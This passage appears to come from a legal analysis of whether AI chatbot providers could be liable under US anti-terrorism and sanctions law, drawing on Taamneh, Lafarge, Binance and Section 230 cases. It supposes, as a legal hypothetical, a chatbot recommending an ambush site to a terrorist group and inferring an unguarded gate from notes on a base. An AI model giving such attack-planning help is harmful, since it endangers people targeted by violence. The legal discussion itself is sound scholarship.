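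AI providers are in a similar position when they know that some unidentified share of their users are terrorists. But as Judge Pillard notes, the Court in *Smith & Wesson* distinguished the morphine wholesaler in *Direct Sales*, which had offered a doctor special discounts on his largest orders despite warnings from law enforcement. The result could change for an AI company that gave a suspicious customer a volume discount after the FBI warned it about them, because it would look much more like the wholesaler.

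*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided in March 2026, went further. Record labels had sued Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers downloaded pirated songs. The labels said Cox had ignored more than 163,000 infringement notices, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A plaintiff can show that intent only by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

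If the rule from *Cox* applied to terrorism, a general-purpose chatbot would almost never meet the test for liability. Cox was not held liable even though it kept serving subscribers after receiving notices about infringement on its network. But *Cox* was a copyright case, and judges developed copyright's rules on secondary liability themselves. Congress wrote "knowingly" into § 2333(d) and told courts to use *Halberstam*, so a court cannot simply replace that test with the one from *Cox*.

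Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the majority's rule was too narrow even for copyright. According to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, she would have kept other forms of secondary liability and drew on *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. She still agreed that Cox should win, which is encouraging for AI providers because her approach is closer than the majority's to the one courts would use in a terrorism case.

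In June 2026 the Court also rejected aiding-and-abetting claims by Falun Gong practitioners over human rights abuses abroad. Washington Legal Foundation's *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Rejects Expansion of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2026) praises the decision for refusing to expand judges' common-law powers. The decision should matter less to suits by terrorism victims, because Congress expressly gave them a right to sue.

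### Recommending a video and writing a plan

Unlike a recommendation algorithm, which picks from material that other people have made, a chatbot writes something new. A provider would argue that this makes little difference. The U.S. Supreme Court described the platforms' algorithms as "agnostic as to the nature of the content" because they matched cooking videos and ISIS videos with viewers in the same way. The provider would say that its model likewise responds to whatever users type, and that it offers the model to everyone on the same terms and does nothing special for a terrorist who asks about ambushes.

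The plaintiff would answer that *Taamneh* was about companies that carried other people's messages. Thomas found it sufficient in that case that nobody alleged the platforms did more than transmit information, and a chatbot does much more. Thomas also listed "advising" among the ways to abet an offence and noted that the family had identified no such act. If a user describes a planned attack and the model improves the plan, the victims can quote its advice as evidence of such an act.

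However, the list that includes "advising" describes intentional participation, and a model's advice does not show that anyone at the company intended an attack. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), which the D.C. Circuit cites in *Atchley*, a contract killer had followed a published manual for hit men, and the Fourth Circuit let the victims' families sue the publisher for aiding and abetting murder. The case is useful to plaintiffs because the publisher's help consisted entirely of instructions. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book, and an AI provider is unlikely to concede the same about its model.

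Screening could also count against a provider. The Court noted that the platforms seemed to transmit most content without inspecting it. Many chatbot providers automatically check requests and block some, so a plaintiff could argue that the company's system checked the attacker's question and allowed an answer. A court should be careful with this argument, because an automated check that misses a disguised request is poor evidence that anyone understood it, and companies would have less reason to screen if every miss helped to prove their liability.

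### A planned ambush under the six factors

Suppose a member of a designated group gives a chatbot the route and timetable of a convoy and asks where to attack it. The model recommends a bend in the road, the group follows the advice, and Americans die. The attacker had an ordinary paid account, and no employee read the conversation before the attack. (Section 230, a separate defence, might end the suit before a court reached these questions.)

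The plaintiffs would have a far stronger case than Alassaf's family on the connection to the attack, because the conversation is about this particular ambush. They would therefore have less culpability to prove, but they would still have to prove some.

The nature of the act favours the plaintiffs. In *Halberstam*, bookkeeping mattered because a burglar has to turn stolen goods into money. An ambush similarly needs a good location, which the model supplied. The amount of help is more debatable. The provider would point out that the group already had fighters, weapons and the convoy's timetable, and could have studied a map. It would add that the model was available to the general public, which is relevant to this factor under *Taamneh*. The plaintiffs would reply that the location of the attack that killed their relatives came from the model.

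None of the company's employees were present at the bend in the road. Their absence does not help the provider much, since Hamilton was not present at the murder either. The plaintiffs' position would be stronger if the fighters had consulted the model during the ambush, as former Boko Haram members described doing in other operations. Even then, no employee would be there, and *Halberstam* gives little guidance on whether a live connection to software counts as presence.

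One of the provider's best arguments is that the attacker was an ordinary customer who signed up like everyone else and paid the standard price. The plaintiffs could call the conversation a tailored service, and in one sense it was, but the "bespoke dealings" in *Atchley* involved negotiations between people who allegedly knew each other's business. A personalised answer from a machine is weaker evidence that the company associated itself with the attacker. A negotiated contract, with an account manager who visited the customer, would be stronger evidence.

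The plaintiffs' greatest problem is proving the company's state of mind. On these facts, the company knew only in general terms that terrorists use chatbots, which should not be enough under either appeals court's approach. The duration of the help adds little to the plaintiffs' case, because one conversation may have lasted ten minutes. Even a year's subscription would be weak evidence of culpability if the company suspected nothing throughout.

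The provider should therefore win this version of the case. The result could change if a safety reviewer had read the conversation two days before the ambush, understood it and left the account open while the attacker returned to refine the plan. The company would then have known about a specific attack while its model kept helping with it. It could still argue that, like Twitter, it merely failed to close an account, but ISIS posted its own videos on Twitter, whereas this company's system kept writing new advice for the attacker.

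In Washington, that would probably be enough to get the victims past a motion to dismiss. In New York, the provider could also argue that the reviewer was careless and never wanted the attack to succeed. That argument might not work, because the Second Circuit was considering banks distantly connected to the violence, and *Taamneh* lets courts infer culpability more easily when the connection is direct.

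## Lafarge, Binance and what a company is taken to know

Two companies have paid large penalties after designated groups benefited from their business. Lafarge, a French cement maker, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to support ISIS and the al-Nusra Front in Syria. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws. Lafarge's executives bargained with terrorists and discussed it in emails. Binance is the closer comparison for an AI provider, because it ran an automated service for the public and its compliance staff discussed suspect users.

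### Lafarge's deal with ISIS

Lafarge finished building a cement plant in northern Syria in 2010 for about $680 million. Civil war began the next year, and other multinational companies left. Lafarge evacuated its European employees but kept the plant running with its Syrian employees, who had to pass through armed checkpoints to get to work.

In the statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2022), Lafarge admitted to a scheme that paid ISIS and al-Nusra about $5.92 million between August 2013 and October 2014. More than half went to ISIS-controlled suppliers of raw materials, and some was paid as monthly "donations". The rest varied with Lafarge's cement sales, and executives compared these payments to taxes. In return, ISIS let the company's trucks through and agreed to make competing Turkish cement more expensive or keep it out.

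Lafarge had its customers make the sales-based payments, then cut its prices to reimburse them. It also sent sales reports to ISIS so that the group could check it was getting its full share, according to the US Department of Justice's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support*. Paying through other people did not protect Lafarge, because its executives had designed the arrangement.

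Prosecutors had little difficulty showing what Lafarge knew. In December 2012, nine days after the State Department added al-Nusra to its terrorist list as an alias of al-Qaeda in Iraq, Lafarge's head of security mentioned the listing in an email. According to notes of a September 2013 meeting, it was getting harder to operate without negotiating with "networks classified as terrorists by international organizations and the US". Another executive told an intermediary that Lafarge's name should never appear on certain documents "for obvious reasons".

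According to the agreed facts, Lafarge did not pay the groups out of support for their ideology or methods, but its motive made no difference to its guilt under § 2339B.

Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary paid $777.78 million, about eleven times the revenue they had earned through the scheme. The case was the Justice Department's first prosecution of a company for material support. According to the plea agreement, Holcim, a competitor that bought Lafarge in 2015, did not examine the Syrian business in the months after the purchase. An AI company that buys a smaller one could inherit a similar problem.

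### The French verdict

The US plea agreement noted that the individuals responsible could be prosecuted elsewhere. On 13 April 2026 the Paris Criminal Court convicted Lafarge and several former executives of financing terrorism, according to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026). The judges rejected the defence that armed groups had extorted the money, reasoning that Lafarge could have closed the plant and had gained from the deal.

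The court fined the company €1.125 million, the maximum for the terrorism offence. It added a €4.57 million fine for breaking sanctions, which Lafarge owes jointly with four former executives. Both sums are far smaller than the American penalty. The court also sentenced Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, to six years and sent him straight to prison. All the defendants appealed on 28 April, according to the law firm Gide's *Jugement Lafarge*.

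The defendants argued at trial that they did not know about the groups' terrorist activities, according to Justice Rapid Response's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria*. The court concluded from internal documents and press coverage of the war that the defendants must have known. It also held that the recipient need not be on any international list. Gide's complaint that the judges reduced the mental element of the offence to nothing seems overstated, because the prosecution still had to show that Lafarge knew it was paying terrorist organisations.

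Lafarge could learn from newspapers what ISIS was, and its own negotiators told it that it was paying the group. But an AI provider will not find out from a newspaper who opened a particular account.

### Binance's guilty plea

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violating sanctions law. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion. The Treasury announced two settlements the same day, one for $3.4 billion over money laundering and one for $968.6 million over sanctions, though the totals partly overlap. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and was sentenced to four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, according to The Block's *Judge blocks Binance from pushing class action suits over token sales*.

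The Treasury found that Binance had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions, including some that involved Hamas, al-Qaeda and ISIS. Binance's staff had discussed users linked to such groups. In a separate 2023 complaint, the US commodities regulator quoted a 2019 chat in which the chief compliance officer explained to a colleague that terrorists usually send small sums, and the colleague replied that $600 would barely buy an AK-47.

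At a court hearing in January 2025, Binance's lawyer described staff remarks as "gallows humor", according to Inner City Press. He also acknowledged that in July 2020 the company had allowed "a Hamas VIP to be quietly off-boarded". The victims' lawyer replied that Binance had let the customers leave with their funds and told them they had been flagged.

A charge under § 2339B looks possible on those facts. If a responsible employee believed that a customer belonged to Hamas, processing the final withdrawal plausibly meant knowingly providing a service to Hamas. Prosecutors did not bring that charge, but the case ended in a plea bargain, which reflects only what both sides would accept. The missing charge is therefore weak evidence about what § 2339B covers.

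The charges they did bring were easier to prove, because none required showing that Binance knew a particular customer was a terrorist. Two of them depended on rules that require financial businesses to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. AI providers have no general duty of that kind.

The sanctions charge would apply more easily to AI providers. Binance's software automatically matched buyers with sellers, and it paired American users with people in Iran for trades worth about $898 million. No employee chose those trades, but managers knew that Binance had Iranian customers and that the software would match some of them with Americans, and they let it continue. A company can therefore commit a crime through an automated system if the people in charge know what the system will do.

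An AI provider also knows that its model will answer some terrorists. Binance, however, had records placing many of its customers in Iran and could have blocked them. An AI provider cannot block a designated group's accounts if it cannot tell which ones they are, although it could block an account that it had already identified.

### The victims' suits against Binance

Forty victims of the October 2023 attacks on Israel, or their representatives, sued in *Raanan v. Binance*. In February 2025 Judge John Koeltl, in New York, dismissed their claim that Binance had itself committed terrorism but let them pursue a claim of aiding and abetting. According to Freshfields' *Crypto Platform Faces Anti-Terrorism Act Claims* (2025), Binance had allegedly received reports in 2019 and 2020 that Hamas was using its platform.

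Binance's lawyer had argued that the plaintiffs accused it only of "non-feasance", or failure to act, according to Lee's (2025) report from the courtroom. That argument had worked for Twitter in *Taamneh*. Koeltl rejected it because US law required Binance to check its customers and report suspicious activity, whereas Twitter had no comparable duty. He also read the requirement of general awareness generously, describing it as "something less than full, or fully focused, recognition" (quoted by King & Spalding).

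Other judges have since ruled the opposite way. On 6 March 2026 another New York judge dismissed *Troell v. Binance*, which concerned dozens of attacks by several designated groups. Freshfields' *Another Court Rejects ATA Claims After the Second Circuit’s Decision in Ashley* (2026) notes that the allegations were essentially the same as in *Raanan*. Between the *Raanan* and *Troell* rulings, the Second Circuit decided *Ashley*, the case about banks and attacks in Afghanistan.

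The *Troell* plaintiffs alleged that Binance had helped users evade sanctions, obstructed law enforcement and warned terrorist-linked customers when its compliance tools flagged them. They also traced $121 million through wallets allegedly linked to designated groups. The judge still found no sign that Binance had meant to help with the attacks. She noted that its weak controls applied to all users, not only terrorists.

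In late May a federal judge in Washington dismissed another suit over the October 2023 attacks, *Atzili v. Islamic Republic of Iran*. According to *US court rejects Hamas victims’ claims against Binance for sanctions compliance failures* (Lester, 2026), liability would have required a direct financial relationship with Hamas or conduct aimed at furthering its activities. The claim, which concerned a service open to everyone, failed even though the appeals court in Washington had revived the case against the drug companies four months earlier.

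Cahill (2026), a law firm that represents Binance, counts *Atzili* as the third such dismissal of the year and says the plaintiffs cannot refile those claims. *Binance Escapes Another Terrorism Financing Suit, For Now* (Ruscoe, 2026) reports that an Alabama judge also dismissed a complaint in March but let the victims revise it. In another case, Stein Mitchell (2025) and other firms sued in North Dakota on behalf of 306 American victims.

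The last remaining claim in *Raanan* is now vulnerable because of the recent decisions. Law360's *Raanan et al v. Binance Holdings Limited et al* reported on 11 May 2026 that Binance had cited them in asking the court to dismiss the claim. Even if the claim survives, Koeltl's ruling would help plaintiffs less against an AI company, because he relied on the special duties of financial businesses.

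In *Troell*, the judge stressed that nobody accused Binance of giving the groups weapons or advanced technology, or of handling payments for the means of attack. That reasoning could count against an AI provider, because a model that wrote guidance software for a missile would have supplied something much closer to the attack than an exchange account. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the company was culpable.

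### When employees' knowledge becomes the company's

A company has no mind, so prosecutors usually prove its knowledge through its employees. The basic federal rule comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a case about a railway's illegal rebates to favoured customers. As Just Security explains, the Supreme Court held that a company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit.

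The employee does not have to be an executive. Suppose a junior salesperson at an AI company learns that a customer is buying for ISWAP and renews the contract anyway to meet a monthly target. The company could be guilty even if its written policy forbade the sale. A good compliance programme might persuade prosecutors not to charge the company, but it is not a complete defence.

Deciding what a company knows is harder when no single employee knows all the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly visited the bank and withdrew more than $10,000 in cash each time, using several cheques that were each for less. The law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but it did not. The trial judge told the jury to treat the combined knowledge of the bank's employees as the bank's own. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning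 that large companies divide information among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

Pooling employees' knowledge in this way remains controversial. In a civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation in 2010, the D.C. Circuit refused to let a jury find guilty knowledge by combining information that several employees held innocently. *Bank of New England* is also narrower than people sometimes suggest. Besides pooled knowledge, the jury had to find that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties before it could convict.

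At an AI company, pooling might combine what a billing clerk knows with what a researcher on the security team knows. The clerk has the name and telephone number of a customer in Maiduguri, in northeast Nigeria. The researcher has read that a man with the same name and number buys supplies for ISWAP. The clerk and the researcher have never spoken. A prosecutor would say that the company knew it was serving ISWAP, because it held both facts.

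The company should have the better argument. The bank had a legal duty to bring the relevant information together in a report, and § 2339B imposes no equivalent duty on AI providers. "Knowingly" would also lose much of its meaning if it covered a connection that no one had made. The company would lose this defence once the researcher searched the billing records, recognised the name and believed it was the same man.

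Prosecutors could also return to the argument that an AI system does an employee's job. Just Security predicts that companies will become more likely to be held criminally liable for the acts of AI agents, and cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). An airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. But the claim was for negligence, so the tribunal did not have to decide what the airline knew. Although the case is good authority for holding a company to what its chatbot tells customers, it gives little support for treating the chatbot's inferences as the company's knowledge.

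### Wilful blindness

A company also cannot escape liability by keeping its employees from finding out the facts. The Supreme Court set out the modern test for deliberate ignorance in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

The Court drew on criminal law to require that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Carelessness and recklessness do not meet this test. The Court also rejected the lower court's standard of "deliberate indifference to a known risk", partly because that standard did not require active efforts to avoid the truth.

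This rule is fairly favourable to AI providers. A company might estimate that several hundred of its millions of users belong to designated groups without believing that any particular user probably does. Having too few safety staff would not normally count as a deliberate step either. A plaintiff could call it negligent, but § 2339B requires more than negligence.

The position changes when the suspicion concerns a specific customer. A manager meets both parts of the test if the police warn him that an account probably belongs to ISWAP and he tells his staff not to open the file. Contracts under which a provider stores no conversations are harder to judge. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want them, so offering them to everyone is not wilful blindness, but moving a suspected ISWAP account onto such a contract to avoid seeing its messages very likely would be.

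In a 2020 message that the commodities regulator quoted, the Binance employee responsible for reporting money laundering wrote that "we see the bad, but we close 2 eyes". A person who sees wrongdoing and then ignores it still knows about it, so a court would not need the doctrine of wilful blindness to find that person guilty, even though the remark sounds like a confession of it.

### Whether indifference is a defence

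Just Security concludes that knowledge is generally not enough for secondary criminal liability, even when the company was indifferent or gave some assistance. It relies mainly on the contrast between Backpage, which coached its criminal customers, and FedEx, which treated criminal customers like any others.

The FedEx case is weaker support than it first appears. The government dropped the case without explaining why, so no court ruled on whether FedEx's conduct was criminal. The judge had also asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly but had never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy. UPS, its main competitor, had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. A cautious lawyer would not take the outcome as permission to ignore a clear warning.

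The conclusion is still right about aiding and abetting and joining a conspiracy, which generally require intent to further someone else's crime. But § 2339B makes material support a separate crime that requires only knowledge.

If FedEx had knowingly kept delivering parcels for ISIS, it could not have defended itself by showing that ISIS paid the normal rate for the normal service. In the real case of Lafarge, the company had no interest in terrorism and wanted to sell cement. Its executives did much more than tolerate a bad customer, since they negotiated the terms, but their profit motive was no defence.

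An AI provider's equal treatment of its users is therefore very useful in a civil suit but much less so in a prosecution under § 2339B, where it mainly helps to show that the company did not know whom it was serving. If other evidence proves that the company knew, equal treatment does little to help its defense.

The Justice Department's policy may be more lenient than the statute. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who then led its Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" and that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about cryptocurrency but called the law "technology neutral". His remarks should reassure companies that publish open-weight models, but they offer less reassurance to a company that hosts a model and keeps serving a customer it knows to be ISIS. A later administration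 could also abandon the policy.

### Sanctions without proof of knowledge

The government can also use terrorism sanctions, which allow civil penalties without proof of knowledge. The ban on dealing with people listed under Executive Order 13224 covers services, probably including both free and paid chatbot accounts. It also applies to businesses at least half owned by listed persons, even if the businesses themselves are not listed.

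The maximum civil penalty in 2025 was $377,700 for each violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. The amount depends heavily on what the company knew. Under the Treasury's enforcement guidelines, the starting point for an honest mistake that a company reports itself is half the value of the transaction, which is $10 for a $20 subscription. If managers knew about the customer or acted recklessly, the Treasury can treat the case as egregious and start from half or all of the maximum. A wilful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

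Software companies have already paid such penalties. In 2023 Microsoft paid the Treasury almost $3 million because its software and services had reached customers under sanctions, mostly in Russia and Crimea. Microsoft made many of the sales through resellers and often lacked complete information about the final customer. The case did not involve terrorism, but an AI provider that sells access through other companies' apps has a similar problem.

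Providers might try to use the exemption for informational materials as a defence. Congress has barred the president from using the main sanctions statute to restrict trade in information in any format, including publications, films, photographs and artworks. In 2020 Judge Carl Nichols, who later dismissed *Atzili*, relied partly on this exemption when he blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to remove TikTok from app stores.

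The Treasury interprets the exemption narrowly, even though a model's output is information in the everyday sense. The Treasury's Iran regulations, for example, exclude material that was not "fully created and in existence" when the transaction took place. Under this reading, the exemption covers a book that is already printed but not an answer that a chatbot composes for the customer. The published parameters of an open-weight model are more likely to qualify, because the file is finished before anyone downloads it.

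The statute does not contain the words "fully created", and publishers challenged the Treasury's reading in 2004. The Treasury responded by licensing ordinary publishing work, which left the legal question unsettled. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a provider would have a reasonable chance of defeating the limit. Even if it won, it could still be prosecuted under § 2339B, which has no exemption for informational materials.

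The Treasury's 2021 guidance for cryptocurrency companies gives some idea of what it expects from an online service. It recommends checking customers against the sanctions lists, blocking internet addresses in embargoed places and watching for suspicious transactions. These measures work best against a whole country under embargo. They would do much less against ISWAP, because it operates in a country that Americans may freely trade with and its AI units reportedly used virtual private networks and subscriptions managed with help from abroad.

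## Force v. Facebook, Gonzalez v. Google and Section 230

Online companies sued under § 2333 have often won before any court considered what they knew, by relying on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from most civil liability for what their users post. Facebook used it to defeat a suit over Hamas attacks in *Force v. Facebook*. The Supreme Court agreed to examine the same defence in *Gonzalez v. Google* but found that it did not need to. An AI provider can use Section 230 only if the information in its model's output came from someone else, and courts have barely begun to consider whether that is the case.

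### What the text protects

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a New York court's 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. Because Prodigy removed some offensive messages, the court treated it as a publisher, liable for defamatory messages that it left up. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden thought the ruling penalised companies for trying to keep pornography away from children. They wrote Section 230 to reverse it, in language that covers much more than pornography.

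The main provision, subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If a reader libels a neighbour in the comments under a news story, the neighbour can sue the reader but not the newspaper. The newspaper is still liable for the story, because its own staff wrote it.

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, the statutory text posted by the National Security Archive, defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same text, and a company that helped create it loses the statute's protection even if a user did most of the work.

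Under one of Section 230's exceptions, subsection (e)(1), nothing in the section may "impair the enforcement" of federal criminal law (govinfo, *Title 47—Telecommunications § 230*). Sections 2339A and 2339B are federal criminal statutes, so Section 230 cannot block a federal prosecution for material support. A provider charged under either statute with knowingly serving ISWAP could not invoke Section 230, even if its model had only repeated other people's words. The exception does not mention state crimes, so a provider might still raise the defence against a state prosecutor.

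### The Hamas attacks and the claim against Facebook

The plaintiffs in the Second Circuit's *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019) were American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2016, or their families. Yaakov Naftali Fraenkel, a teenager, died after a Hamas operative kidnapped him on his way home from school. Another operative drove a car into a crowd at a Jerusalem train station and killed Chaya Zissel Braun, who was three months old. Richard Lakin died after an attack on a bus. Taylor Force, a graduate student, died after being stabbed on the Jaffa boardwalk in Tel Aviv. Menachem Mendel Rivkin was stabbed in the neck and survived.

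The plaintiffs alleged that Hamas leaders and spokesmen ran Facebook pages openly, although Facebook's rules banned them, and that the attackers had seen Hamas posts on the site. Some posts matched the attacks more closely than others. Before the Braun baby's death, Hamas had urged followers to ram cars into people at light rail stations. But the plaintiffs identified no particular post that had encouraged Force's killer.

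The plaintiffs' most original claim in Force v. Facebook concerned the algorithms that choose the posts in each user's newsfeed and suggest friends, groups and events. The plaintiffs called this "matchmaking" and argued that Facebook had gone beyond publishing by bringing Hamas's message to the people most likely to act on it. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2017 because of Section 230.

### Why Facebook won

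The Second Circuit affirmed in July 2019, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. Judge Christopher Droney's majority opinion set out three conditions for the defence. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. Nobody disputed that Facebook met the first condition.

The majority thought giving Hamas a forum and failing to delete its pages were plainly publishing decisions. It reached the same conclusion about the algorithms, because publishers have always matched material with readers. A website that puts an article on its homepage recommends it to every visitor, and one that shows English articles to English speakers targets them. Facebook matched material with readers more effectively, but Droney wrote that it would turn Section 230 "upside down" to remove the protection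 from publishers that became "especially adept" at publishing.

The plaintiffs also argued that Facebook helped "develop" Hamas's posts by making them more visible. The majority replied that a company develops someone else's content only if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Facebook did not edit the posts or suggest edits, and its algorithms treated them the same way as posts about "soccer, Picasso, or plumbers".

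The plaintiffs then argued that their claims fell within the exception for criminal law, because a suit under § 2333 helps to enforce the material-support statutes, which are criminal. The Second Circuit held that the exception covers prosecutions and not civil suits by victims. It relied partly on the exception's heading, "No effect on criminal law", and partly on its wording. The exception protects only "enforcement", whereas another exception preserves the "application" of a privacy statute that has both civil and criminal remedies.

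JASTA, the 2016 law that created aiding-and-abetting liability, did not change the result. Congress said it wanted to give victims the "broadest possible basis" for relief, but it did not mention Section 230, and courts seldom find that one statute has silently repealed another. The statutes' wording therefore leads fairly naturally to an odd outcome, in which a company could in theory be convicted of supporting Hamas while Section 230 protected it from lawsuits by Hamas's victims.

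The ruling leaves some doubt about whether Section 230 bars the injunctions that the Attorney General can seek under § 2339B. The Second Circuit described the statute's criminal-law exception as limited to criminal prosecutions, which would exclude a civil action for an injunction, but the case involved only private plaintiffs. The government could argue that stopping a crime enforces a criminal statute, and that one of the criminal provisions named in the exception also lets the Attorney General seek injunctions.

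### Katzmann's dissent

Chief Judge Robert Katzmann agreed that the criminal-law exception did not cover the victims' suit, though he found the question closer than his colleagues did. He disagreed with them about some of the algorithms, which he compared to an acquaintance who reads everything two authors have written, tells one that they would get along, and passes on the other's contact details. He reasoned that this would not make the acquaintance the publisher of the other author's books.

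In Katzmann's view, when Facebook suggested friends, groups and events, it sent its own message that the user would like these people, and the suggestions built new social networks. He thought Facebook could stop introducing terrorists to one another without changing or deleting any posts. He would have let the claims about the suggestions go ahead but thought Section 230 still covered the newsfeed. He also acknowledged that the plaintiffs might never have connected the suggestions to the attacks.

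The majority's argument is persuasive for the newsfeed, because any website with more than one article has to put them in some order. It is weaker for friend suggestions, because no user wrote the message that two people should meet. However, both opinions assumed that Hamas had written the posts, and the majority stressed that Facebook passed them on materially unaltered. That description would not fit a chatbot that composes an ambush plan, so *Force* would help an AI provider less than the result suggests.

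Katzmann also noted that the plaintiffs had described Facebook's algorithms as "expert advice or assistance". That phrase was a stretch for friend suggestions, but it fits a repair plan written by a chatbot well.

*Force* is still influential. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithms had radicalised the man who murdered nine worshippers at a church in Charleston. TechFreedom's *Patterson v Meta 230 Brief* (2026), which relies on *Force*, reports that the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in October 2025. The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech.

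### Gonzalez v. Google

The Supreme Court had a chance to settle the disagreement in 2023. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American, was one of 130 people ISIS killed in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google over ISIS's use of YouTube. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of the claims, but not the claim that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, which failed for other reasons.

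The Supreme Court agreed to decide how Section 230 applies to targeted recommendations, as Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision* explains. The Court also agreed to hear *Taamneh*. When the platforms won that case, the Gonzalez family had little basis left for its claims, because its lawyer had conceded that the allegations in the two cases were materially identical. In a three-page unsigned opinion in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), the justices declined to address Section 230 and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

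The justices had seemed unsure what to do at oral argument that February. The family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, argued that even YouTube's thumbnails were partly its own content, because each combines a user's picture with a web address that YouTube creates. Justice Samuel Alito asked whether YouTube would have to give up thumbnails to be protected. Justice Elena Kagan said the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet" and suggested leaving the matter to Congress, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

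Justice Neil Gorsuch contrasted generative AI with software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which a definition in Section 230 covers. He treated those activities as normally protected, but said that artificial intelligence now "generates poetry" and "generates polemics", which goes beyond picking or digesting, "and that is not protected".

Immediately after this remark, Gorsuch said "let's assume that's right" and went on to ask whether YouTube's recommendations were similar. Commentators often quote the remark as his opinion on chatbots, but it shows only how one justice might approach the question, and it binds no court.

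After *Gonzalez*, judges can also avoid the Section 230 question. In *Force*, in 2019, the Second Circuit ruled on Section 230 and did not reach Facebook's argument that it had not assisted Hamas. Since *Taamneh*, a judge can often dismiss a weak terrorism suit by finding no culpable assistance, without deciding who wrote a chatbot's answer.

### Three answers under the material contribution test

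Courts developed the material contribution test for cases in which a company did something to another person's content. In *FTC v. LeadClick* (2016), LeadClick had told advertisers how to edit fake news stories that promoted weight-loss products, and the Second Circuit held that it had helped to develop the stories. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing site made users choose from set answers to questions about matters such as sex and family status. The Ninth Circuit held the site partly responsible for the resulting discrimination.

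A company does not become the creator of other people's information just by presenting it in a new form. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), dishonest locksmiths gave search engines false or vague locations, sometimes only an area code, which the search engines displayed as exact points on a map. The D.C. Circuit held that the search engines were still showing other people's information, because a neutral algorithm had translated it without materially changing it.

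Now suppose the victims of an attack sue over three answers that a chatbot gave the attacker.

If an attacker asks about a captured radio, the model might search the web and quote a hobbyist's post word for word, with a link. The hobbyist is then the information content provider, and the AI company has only selected the post. *Force* and *Marshall's Locksmith* both suggest that Section 230 protects the company in this case. The protection would not cover a sentence the model added about adapting the instructions to the attacker's own equipment. Judge Katzmann, who dissented in part in *Force*, might also have treated "this is the best guide for you" as a message from the company.

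An attacker might upload 60 pages of notes on an army base and ask for a one-page summary. Because he supplied all the facts, the provider would cite *Marshall's Locksmith* and the definition that Gorsuch mentioned, which covers software that can "digest" or "translate" content. The victims would reply that the definition describes which software can qualify for protection, and does not make every summary somebody else's work. A faithful summary probably would be protected. But if the model compared the guards' shifts and noted that the north gate was empty at dawn, which the notes never said, the most useful fact in the summary would have come from the model.

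In the convoy ambush example, the model composes a new plan when it recommends a bend in the road. The attacker supplied the route and the purpose, but the company's system worked out the advice, which no earlier author had written, so the company seems responsible for it at least "in part". The company did more than LeadClick, which only suggested changes to text that others had written.

The provider has an argument even about the ambush plan. Under the test, a company is responsible for content if it contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and describing where a road bends is not unlawful. LeadClick's advertisements were deceptive regardless of who read them, whereas this advice became harmful because of the attacker's purpose, which only he contributed. However, judges devised the test to decide when a company shares responsibility for someone else's content. If nobody else wrote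 the plan, the company does not meet the statute's basic condition that the information come from "another" provider.

### Whether output is the provider's own content

Generative models are valuable because they produce something new. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that a chatbot that only copied existing text would add little to a search engine. Providers might respond that a model remixes its training data, so the people who wrote the data are the real authors. But people also write by rearranging words they have read, as the law professor Eugene Volokh has observed, and nobody considers their teachers the authors.

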